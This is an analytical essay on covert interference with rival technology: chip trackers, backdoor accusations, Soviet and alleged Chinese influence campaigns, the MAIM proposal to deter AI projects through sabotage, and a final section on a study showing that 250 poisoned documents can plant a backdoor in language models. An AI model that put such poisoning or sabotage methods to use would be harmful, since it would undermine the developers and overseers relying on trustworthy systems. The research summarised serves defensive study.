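The servers came from Dell and Super Micro and contained Nvidia or AMD chips. Crouse (2025) reports in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* that the trackers were usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the server. The sources did not know who had placed the trackers, but thought the Commerce Department's export enforcement bureau was probably involved, according to The American Bazaar. TechCentral.ie (2025) noted that the US government had not publicly acknowledged the practice.

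The report is credible because American investigators have used such trackers for decades (Fortune, 2025), and smugglers evidently expected them. In court papers from another 2025 case, one suspect tells another to look carefully for a tracker. Nobody has shown publicly that Megaspeed's shipments contained trackers.

These devices record where a shipment goes. Nothing in the reporting suggests that they read data or interfered with the chips. Such tracking is not covert action under American law because it is traditional law enforcement. But a buyer in China who finds a tracker learns that a foreign government has had access to the inside of the server, and has no way to know what else it did there.

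### The proposal to make chips report their location

Some American lawmakers want to check openly where exported AI chips end up, which the trackers do in secret. Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to verify the location of AI chips after their sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). He later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for showing whether they have been diverted.

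The strictest option is a "ping", in which the chip answers a message from a computer at a known place. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a thousandth of a second. A chip that replies within two thousandths of a second must be within about 200 kilometres of that computer, because the signal has to travel there and back. Someone can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer without stealing the secret key that identifies it. The method can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a chip that doesn't reply may be in China, broken or disconnected.

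The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Three security companies have backed the bill, but they make location technology and would profit if it passed.

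In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act, and observers expected a final text in December. The version a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of pings. Rehman (2026) objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a company expecting an inspection could move smuggled chips beforehand. The committee's version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement. The clause Rehman quotes concerns the location of chips and does not require a way to switch them off.

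### China's accusation against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company and demanded an explanation of alleged "backdoors" (hidden ways for an outsider to get in) in the chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

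Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and that such features would help hackers. Nobody has publicly shown otherwise. The Reuters report on trackers, which appeared two weeks later, does not support the Chinese claim, because finding a tracker in a box does not show that the chips inside have a backdoor.

Nvidia could be telling the truth and a Chinese buyer could still be at risk, because someone else could alter a server after it left the factory. A 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden describes employees intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign targets, adding surveillance devices and sending it on. Photographs published with the document showed a box from the American company Cisco, which said it had not cooperated.

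### What a buyer can check

Someone who wanted to alter an AI server could change the chip's design, the firmware (the basic software built into a device) or later updates. A design change is very hard to find, but the manufacturer must plan it years ahead and cannot easily undo it. It would also reach every buyer of that model, unless the manufacturer produced a separate version, as Crypto AG did. Firmware is easier to change and to target at one buyer. Updates are the most flexible, because a supplier can deliver an unaltered product and decide later whether to misuse its access.

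A buyer can compare firmware with a trusted copy, refuse automatic updates and take some servers apart. It can also run the same calculation on chips from different manufacturers and compare the results. Keeping the servers off the internet and watching their traffic makes it harder for a hidden function to receive commands or send data. In this respect a spying chip would be easier to detect than one of Crypto AG's machines, which never had to contact anyone.

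None of these checks can prove that equipment is clean. Suppose someone has altered 10 servers in a shipment of 10,000. If the buyer takes 100 apart and spots every alteration in them, it still has about a 90 percent chance of missing all ten altered servers. It would have to take apart roughly 2,600 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Tests of working chips, like tests of a stolen AI model, can miss a function that needs a particular trigger. A clean result also covers only the hardware and software that the buyer examined, so it does not cover later updates.

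The trade-off between secrecy and effect also limits the intervener. Altering ten servers might be enough to reveal where a shipment went, but damaging a project that has thousands of other servers would require altering many more or making the fault spread from a few to the rest.

### How suspicion alone changes what buyers do

In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Super Micro circuit boards that reached Apple, Amazon and other American companies. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied it, China's government rejected the allegation, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Super Micro's shares still fell about 40 percent in a day.

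China's doubts about Nvidia had a similar effect without any public proof. In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, and the Xiluodu dam, one of China's largest, stopped using Western industrial chips over security concerns, according to headlines collected by the Hoover Institution. That October Nvidia's chief executive said the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

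Security fears were only part of the reason. American controls had already blocked Nvidia's best chips, and Beijing had long wanted to build up its own manufacturers. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had taken offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Beijing may have found the backdoor accusation a convenient way to push companies towards domestic chips they did not want to buy.

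If the United States wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, as Lutnick said, then suspicion of those chips worked against that aim. If it wanted to limit China's computing power, a Chinese boycott could help for a few years, while Chinese chips remained scarcer and weaker. In either case, foreign intelligence services would get fewer chances to alter the chips China uses. Most of Crypto AG's customers lacked the engineers to build good cipher machines and stayed with the company despite the warnings, but China has the engineers and money to replace its foreign suppliers.

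## Secret campaigns against a foreign technology: the neutron bomb and American data centres

A government that cannot tamper with a rival's technology can try to turn the public against it. New weapons and data centres need political approval, and in a democracy their opponents can block it. The CIA had used secret money and planted articles to influence Chilean voters, and in 1977 the Soviet Union used some of the same methods against an American nuclear weapon. In 2026, American politicians and technology companies accused China of secretly stirring up opposition to data centres.

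### The campaign against the neutron bomb

The "neutron bomb" was a warhead for short-range missiles and artillery. It produced more radiation and less blast than other nuclear weapons, so NATO could use it to kill the crews of invading Soviet tanks while doing less damage to nearby towns. Critics feared that leaders would be more willing to use such a weapon, making nuclear war more likely. According to van Dijk's *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (2015), a history based on Dutch, German and American records, the public first learned of the weapon on 6 June 1977, when the journalist Walter Pincus reported in the *Washington Post* that he had found it in a budget document.

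The Soviet campaign began the next month. A CIA study from September 1977, declassified with *Meeting with HPSCI Staffer Loch Johnson, 16 February 1978* (1978), tracked more than 3,000 items of Soviet commentary a week. The neutron bomb hardly featured in the commentary in early July but dominated it from 25 July to 14 August.

Much of the campaign was open. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* printed an appeal by 28 communist parties, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later wrote to Western heads of government. But the Soviets hid their control of groups that looked independent. One of these, the World Peace Council, announced a "Week of Action" in August, and sympathetic groups protested in Turkey, Peru and West Germany. The CIA thought these groups were supposed to draw in non-communists, so that a Soviet effort would look like a general public reaction. It also believed the Soviets placed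 articles in the non-communist press where they could. But the article it called "priceless" to them appeared openly in the *International Herald Tribune*, signed by a Soviet Nobel laureate.

The campaign did best in the Netherlands. The Dutch Communist Party had just lost five of its seven seats in the lower house of parliament and needed a popular cause. With Soviet and East German support, it launched "Stop the Neutron Bomb", which eventually collected 1.2 million signatures. The Dutch security service seems to have had informants in the party who reported on its meetings with Soviet and East German officials. In March 1978 the Dutch defence minister resigned over the weapon, and parliament passed a non-binding resolution against producing it.

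Western governments therefore knew about the Soviet role early on, but this did not help them much, because people who had signed a petition against the neutron bomb still disliked the weapon after learning that communists had organised the petition.

### The $100 million figure

American officials often said the campaign cost $100 million, but they used the figure in two senses. President Reagan said in 1981 that the Soviet Union had spent about that much in Western Europe alone, and William Casey, his CIA director, made a similar claim in 1984, according to Ferran's *Inside a '$100 Million' Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago*. But a CIA report from about 1982 estimated that the United States would have to spend more than $100 million to duplicate the campaign. This estimate doesn't measure what Moscow spent, since Moscow already owned its newspapers and had a network of friendly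 organisations.

Van Dijk could not find the basis for the CIA's figure and thinks it looks high. He cites an estimate that East Germany spent about half a million guilders (roughly $250,000) opposing the weapon, and that a fifth of this money went to the Dutch communists. The estimate leaves out Soviet spending, but it suggests that the most successful part of the campaign was fairly cheap.

The CIA also had a reason to make the campaign look impressive. In February 1978 it sent its study to a House subcommittee that was examining the agency's relations with the media. An internal note recommended sending it because "it helps our cause to demonstrate the media capability of the Soviets".

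### Why Carter put off production

In April 1978 President Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb. Casey later credited the Soviets with changing Carter's mind, and a Hungarian Communist Party official called the campaign one of the most successful since the Second World War. Both men had reasons to exaggerate Soviet influence. Robert Gates, who had served on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, wrote more cautiously that the campaign had probably shaped Carter's view "to some extent".

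Carter's immediate problem was that no ally would firmly commit to taking the weapon. West Germany would accept it only if another country did too, and the Netherlands clearly would not. Carter also had doubts. He had made arms reduction a central aim and, according to his national security adviser, did not want the world to see him as "an ogre". His secretary of state had told him in July 1977 that the Europeans would accept the weapon under pressure but "would breathe easier if you should cancel".

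The timing also suggests that the Soviets mostly exploited an existing controversy. State Department analysts called the campaign "reactive" in a report in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1981). They found that it became massive only after the weapon had caused an outcry in West Germany, where the Social Democrat Egon Bahr attacked it in his party's magazine on 21 July. This is compatible with the CIA's description of a planned operation. By the CIA's account, Moscow was preparing propaganda on four subjects in early July, including Israel and South Africa, and the neutron bomb was the one that caught on.

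The best evidence against a decisive Soviet role is the weaker Western reaction to cruise missiles. These probably worried Soviet planners more than the neutron bomb did, and Soviet writers kept mentioning them, but the State Department found that Western audiences were much less interested. If propaganda alone could have created a mass movement, Moscow would presumably have created one against the more dangerous weapon.

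Van Dijk concludes that Western opposition had relatively little to do with communist propaganda. Dutch officials wrote internal memos against the weapon in the summer of 1977 for their own reasons, and he found no evidence that Carter singled out Dutch resistance when changing course. Van Dijk probably gives the Dutch organisers slightly too little credit, because they turned a widespread dislike of the weapon into 1.2 million signatures. But even in the Netherlands, the Soviets were helping people who already agreed with them. The victory was temporary, as Reagan ordered production of the weapon in 1981.

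### The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts

By August 2026, AI companies were struggling to get local consent for data centres. Protests had reached 42 American states, and more than 500 temporary bans were in place or had been adopted, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Many opponents blamed data centres for higher electricity bills.

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Its report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), called the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators asked ChatGPT in Chinese for short comments and pictures in English, which fake accounts posing as Americans from various backgrounds then posted on the social network X.

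One set of comic strips dealt with capacity auctions, in which a grid operator pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is high. The accounts used the strips to argue that AI was driving up these payments and that ordinary households would bear the cost. They posted the strips with links to real news stories, and much of the material was not false, but they deceived readers about who was posting it.

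The operators exposed themselves partly by using ChatGPT for office work. They asked it to polish internal reports that described their aims, their plans for believable everyday personas and their use of backup accounts to survive bans. OpenAI could read these requests and match some of the text and images to posts on X. It concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

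Besides campaigning against data centres, the operators tried to get ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, but it refused. They also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and urged a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about America's "dark side".

OpenAI called the second group "Tech and Tariffs". It produced cartoons that attacked American trade and technology policy, with instructions to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. The operators used terms typical of China's police system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Their accounts on X seemed connected to others that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

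Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no visible response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of a scale for how far such campaigns spread. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, told reporters that "the debate existed already" (Axios, *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*).

### The bot farm on X

In August 2026, X announced it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 fake accounts. About 200 of them, or 0.1 percent, had posted about American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. X did not say who ran the accounts, what the rest had posted or how many people had seen any of the posts.

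Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an unusual hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January. They came from at least 59 accounts, none of which had drawn any engagement. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Some of the posts had already appeared in OpenAI's report, so X and OpenAI were at least partly describing the same campaign.

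"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. His search covered one hashtag and fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, so other posts may have reached real people, but X has published nothing to suggest that they did. X's announcement received 3.2 million views, so far more people heard about the Chinese posts from X than saw them.

OpenAI needs data centres to train and run its models, and X's owner, Elon Musk, needs them for his own AI business. Both benefit if the public thinks the opposition to data centres is foreign. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, advised taking such research "with a pinch of salt". OpenAI's report is still fairly credible, because it published examples and admitted that the campaign had failed. A company that wanted to blame China would have gained more by reporting that the campaign had worked. X's statement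 deserves less trust because it left out the figures that would show whether the accounts mattered.

Until a few years ago, social networks often gave outside researchers data on the accounts they removed. Renée DiResta helped run one of the main research groups, the Stanford Internet Observatory. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she describes six networks linked to China and Iran that Twitter, as X was then called, exposed before the 2022 American elections. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84 percent got no likes. DiResta thinks X was right to remove the accounts it disclosed in August, but should have let others check how much those accounts had achieved.

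### The case that China is trying to slow American AI

China has an obvious motive, because American AI companies cannot expand without data centres. OpenAI also pointed to a precedent from 2022, when fake accounts that researchers traced to China attacked an Australian company's plan for a rare-earth plant in Texas. The accounts later targeted two other companies that threatened China's dominance of these metals. In both industries, the accounts targeted foreign businesses in a field that Beijing had declared a national priority.

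Some American lawmakers went much further than OpenAI. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate what he called "a network of foreign actors, led by the Chinese Communist Party". In June the leaders of a House committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing. They cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia, but the estimate covered all opposition, not only opposition that foreigners had influenced.

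John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, was more measured. In the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), he said Americans had "legitimate questions about data centers" but accused the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting the debate, openly through state media and by "more disguised methods". In *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Owen (2026) likewise argued that actors linked to the party had "aggressively amplified" American critics while Beijing subsidised its own data centres.

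The most substantial claims concern Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy American who lives in Shanghai. His network gave about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, and a *New York Times* investigation found that groups in the network published material closely aligned with Chinese government positions. In June 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American think tank, reported that the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small Marxist party that shares leaders with Singham's nonprofits, had joined 21 local campaigns against data centres in 14 states. The institute linked these campaigns to $23.6 billion in delayed or blocked investment, but also wrote that American opposition was "real and mostly homegrown". Cotton acknowledged that prosecutors had not charged any organisation in the network under the law on foreign agents.

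### The case that the opposition is American

Masley went through these reports one by one in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (August 2026). He agrees that Singham's network promotes Chinese government positions, but notes that the Bitcoin Policy Institute did not show that Singham funds the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which was founded long before he began financing the network. Masley thinks the party clearly led only one of the campaigns, in Prince George's County, Maryland. It trained residents to canvass and collected 20,000 signatures, and the county executive paused permits for data centres. Elsewhere it mostly joined residents who were already organised. In Tucson, Arizona, the project it had opposed moved outside the city and went ahead.

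Like the Dutch communists in 1977, the party had its own reasons to join a popular cause. But historians can document meetings between Dutch communists and Soviet officials about the neutron bomb, and nobody has published comparable evidence of Chinese instructions about data centres.

Masley also found that some of the most widely repeated figures were unrelated to China. Cotton's letter, for example, mentioned more than $2 billion in foreign-funded donations to American advocacy groups. The money came from European donors, mostly over about ten years, and went to hundreds of groups working on climate, health and other causes. Some of those groups later opposed data centres.

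Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel in April whose speakers included two Chinese researchers. The Bitcoin Policy Institute had also called this panel "the culmination of an influence campaign", but Sanders had demanded a national moratorium on data centres four months before it. His bill would also stop exports of advanced chips to countries without equivalent AI safeguards, which would include China, and that is an unlikely aim for a Chinese influence campaign.

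In another much-cited study, Alethea, a company that sells research on online threats, found about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, objects that most of Alethea's examples were translations or reposts of American journalism, often for readers outside the United States. Alethea told him that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

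Richards's larger complaint is that the accusation makes critics easier to dismiss. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, said his team had found "two cells" there working for China, and named people at a progressive advocacy group and a political consultancy. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at the consultancy, replied that "we are certainly not a Chinese cell", according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). On 25 June O'Leary admitted he had "no evidence" that China had funded any of them. Several of the people he named sued him for defamation.

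### What the polls show

Most recent polls found that Americans did not want a data centre near their homes.

| Poll | When | Opposed to a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | evenly split with supporters |
| University of Pennsylvania | February and March 2026 | 49 percent |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 71 percent |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 71 percent |
| University of Pennsylvania | early August 2026 | 61 percent |

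A Harvard and MIT poll that Axios cited in June was an exception, with 32 percent opposed and 40 percent in favour. The pollsters asked different questions, so their results are hard to compare directly, but the two that repeated their surveys both found that opposition had risen.

The posts that Linvill found ran for only a few days in January, before the rise in the Pennsylvania polls, and can hardly explain it, particularly as nobody seems to have read them. Opposition also crosses party lines. Gallup found that 75 percent of Democrats and about 63 percent of Republicans opposed construction (Fortune, 2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data centre projects in August and said he had done so after listening to constituents, not because of anything from China.

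Polls cannot rule out foreign influence, since a successful campaign would also make opposition grow. But Americans had many other reasons to change their minds, including higher electricity bills and heavy coverage in their own newspapers. WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that researchers at Graphika, a company that tracks online influence campaigns, found that domestic voices led the online opposition.

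### From a fake account to a government

Companies can detect fake accounts by looking at where users log in, which devices they share and whether dozens of new accounts post the same cartoon. DiResta points out that this evidence may show convincingly that a network operates from China, but it does not always reveal who runs the network or whether the government directs it.

In the Bandwagon case, OpenAI traced the accounts to a probable contractor with provincial government clients, but did not show who chose data centres as a subject. A client may have ordered the posts, or may have paid for general criticism of the United States and left the details to the contractor. A contractor that has to show its clients a lot of activity might pick any topic Americans were already angry about. If a province paid for the posts, they were state-sponsored, but that would not prove that leaders in Beijing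 had a plan to slow American AI. To prove that, investigators would need orders, contracts or an informant like those the Dutch service had.

Linvill doubts that a government serious about shaping the debate would have used an American company's chatbot. This is a reasonable argument about these operators, but it is weak evidence about others. OpenAI can catch only people who use its products, and it has reported that Chinese operators are encouraged to run Chinese models on their own computers. The known cases are therefore likely to be the careless ones, and a competent campaign might look like a few dozen ordinary residents complaining about their bills.

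Influence is even harder to measure. The posts on X are an easy case, because posts that nobody reads cannot persuade anyone. For posts that do spread, likes and shares are a poor measure of influence, since fake accounts often promote each other and people often share what they already believe. Political scientists studying foreign interference in elections can at least compare vote shares across many countries, but decisions about data centres depend on local boards, court cases and developers' finances as well as public opinion.

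Comparing counties with and without a Party for Socialism and Liberation campaign would not settle the matter either. The party goes where people are already angry, so those counties would probably block more data centres even without its campaigns. In Prince George's County it clearly did much of the organising, but nobody knows how many of the 20,000 people who signed its petition would have signed one from their neighbours.

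## The proposal to deter rival AI projects by sabotaging them

The secret campaigns against the neutron bomb and American data centres depended on persuading the public. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, describes a more direct way to hold back a rival's technology (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It argues that governments will sabotage any foreign AI project that seems likely to give its owner lasting dominance, and that fear of sabotage could deter them from attempting one. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power would strike first because the other could still destroy it in return.

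Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that their paper makes both a prediction and a recommendation. They predict that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone advises it, and they recommend making those threats orderly enough to prevent a war. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation dangerous.

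### Why a state would fear a rival's superintelligence

The three authors define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one country had it, that country could run huge numbers of expert-level AI scientists and engineers on its computers. It might then develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, or even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that promises would not help much. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American assurance that the system was for peaceful use. Other countries would also be in danger if the developer lost control of the system.

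The proposal is meant above all to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one country could pull decisively ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

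Delaney, of the think tank IAPS, estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. His main reason for doubt is nuclear weapons, because governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks and even a very capable AI might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. MAIM depends on what leaders believe, so a government could attack a project that would never succeed or ignore one that would succeed.

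### From spying to missile strikes

The proposal sets out a ladder of increasingly serious measures. A state starts by spying on a rival's project to learn how advanced it is. If the findings are alarming, the state can sabotage the project covertly, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then bomb them. The most serious measures are attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The ladder is meant to give the rival a chance to back down at each step.

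Under the proposal, governments would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. Agreed inspections would replace some of the spying over time.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival's AI project succeeds. For this reason Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison fits, but it isn't encouraging, because neither the secret sabotage at Natanz nor the bombing that followed ended the programme.

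### Deciding when to attack

A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, argues that MAIM has no usable trigger. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems working on their successors, as the trigger. MIRI replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. A country could also get there gradually, automating a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seemed worth a conflict. An earlier trigger is hard to define, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually also better at AI research, and developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do.

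Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact limits. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They say that where talks fail, early sabotage can show that a rival has crossed a line.

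The power grid example shows that vague threats can coexist with restraint, but rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. An attack on the grid would also be sudden and widely noticed, whereas automated research can grow gradually inside a private company, so the two governments could honestly disagree about whether it had begun. MIRI's objection is therefore strongest where the warning depends on secret sabotage, because a developer who mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault will not learn that it has crossed a line.

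### Whether sabotage could stop a project

MIRI also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay AI development. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice the damage and go back to a saved copy. Frontier projects use different kinds of hardware run by different organisations, so an attack that spread from machine to machine would probably reach only some of them before engineers cut the power. MIRI's author took part in war games where the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he saw no attack, even an unrestricted one, stop development. He admits that the sample is limited.

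If sabotage only delays a project, a government that expects to gain world dominance from it has good reason to continue. MIRI thinks the attacker would then have to threaten something worse, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI. That would turn a fairly limited plan to make one project fail into a threat to punish a whole country.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money and time from research to protection, and might choose less alarming methods. They also argue that AI projects are easy targets because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be put safely underground, most AI companies have lax security, and only a few suppliers make the best chips.

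The Natanz case supports MIRI's view of the likely size of the effect, and an AI developer can restore lost work much more easily than Iran could replace centrifuges. But Hendrycks and Khoja are asking for less than Iran's enemies wanted. They hope to delay superintelligence for some years while governments agree on inspections, and a long series of setbacks could be enough for that. A single setback of a few weeks would matter only if the two countries were almost level in AI development.

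### Seeing into a rival's project

A state can sabotage the right project at the right time only if it knows what its rivals are doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues that finding this out would be much harder than the proposal assumes. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but these may not reveal a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed less computing power than they expected. Progress may also come quickly, or in many laboratories at once. A spy who can check how close a rival is to superintelligence can usually steal its methods as well, so the rival cannot tell which the spy is doing.

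A government could misjudge a rival's AI project in two ways, and either could be disastrous. It might see a large purchase of chips for an ordinary cloud service, conclude that its rival was about to win, and attack. Or it might miss the project that mattered. Fear of missing that project makes a mistaken attack more likely, because a government that waits for better evidence might act too late.

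Hendrycks and Khoja accept these dangers but say any race to superintelligence creates them, with or without MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM causes the dangers, but it doesn't show that MAIM would work despite them, and a policy of preparing attacks gives bad intelligence more opportunity to do harm. Hendrycks and Khoja's main remedy is openness between the rivals. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to obtain them by making the threat.

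MAIM also conflicts with the level of security that many specialists want. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, write that protection would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. It is hard to imagine a company aiming for that level on purpose. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. The experts' ten most important priorities included an American strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems, whereas MAIM relies on the possibility of sabotage to keep the peace.

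### How likely this is

Delaney divides the prediction into three steps and gives each a rough probability. For simplicity, he assumes the United States is the leading developer and China the saboteur, but notes that the roles could be reversed. Russia might have even more reason to attack, since it cannot compete in AI by other means.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence | about 70 percent |
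| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60 percent |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60 percent |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. The result depends heavily on judgements that nobody can test. If each estimate were ten points lower, the result would be 15 percent, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39 percent.

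The second step depends on whether China would attack and whether the attacks would work. China might hold back because it feared retaliation, or because it expected to catch up by copying American models. On the third step, Delaney thinks most Americans would rather accept a negotiated limit than fight a nuclear war, particularly if China accepted the same limit. But American leaders might think China was bluffing or refuse to look weak. Iran's leaders did not give up enrichment under attack, though they had more reason to think their survival was at stake.

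### A threat that must be known and an attack that must be hidden

Deterrence requires the other side to know about the threat, but covert sabotage usually works best when the victim is unaware of it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) tries to combine the two by publicizing a state's readiness to sabotage while keeping particular operations secret.

Suppose a training run keeps failing because of a foreign attack. If the engineers blame their own software, the attacker gains some time but deters nobody, as happened in the early years at Natanz. If the government discovers the attack but not who was responsible, it may be frightened without knowing whom to satisfy or what to stop doing, and it will probably spend more on security. If it knows who was responsible, it can understand the message, but the attacker must be ready for retaliation.

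Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn’t depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who the saboteur is. They are right that investors and officials would hesitate to fund a project they expected somebody to wreck. But a general fear of sabotage is a weak way to enforce a particular limit, because people who fear sabotage usually improve their security rather than find out what the saboteurs want.

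Two governments could get around this if the attacker privately told its rival what it had done and why. The public wouldn't know, so neither leader would have to respond to angry voters. Austin Carson describes this kind of shared silence in the Korean War. It would work only if the victim's government also wanted to keep the secret, and a private AI company that had lost a fortune might not cooperate.

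A state that threatens sabotage also has trouble proving that it can carry out the threat. A nuclear power can display its missiles without making them useless, but a state that has secretly gained access to a rival's data centre cannot prove it without telling the rival's engineers where to look, and they would soon shut it out. The state can still announce that it has skilled hackers and is willing to use them, but its rival has to guess whether they could get into a particular project at a given time.

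Other writers prefer restraint. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both Washington and Beijing. MIRI would set limits much earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders can observe these more easily. All of these proposals still need a way to detect cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments won't accept inspections without pressure. This is probably the best argument for keeping some threat in reserve, although open sanctions could also supply that pressure.

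### What planted training data can do

Data poisoning is the kind of AI sabotage with the most published research. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which anyone can add to. A poisoner plants text that teaches the model a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a certain cue.

Earlier researchers assumed that a poisoner would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). In each model's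 data they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a particular phrase.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. In attacks on the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data.

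These results do not show that 250 documents could cripple a frontier model. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. The largest model tested was small compared with leading systems, and further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

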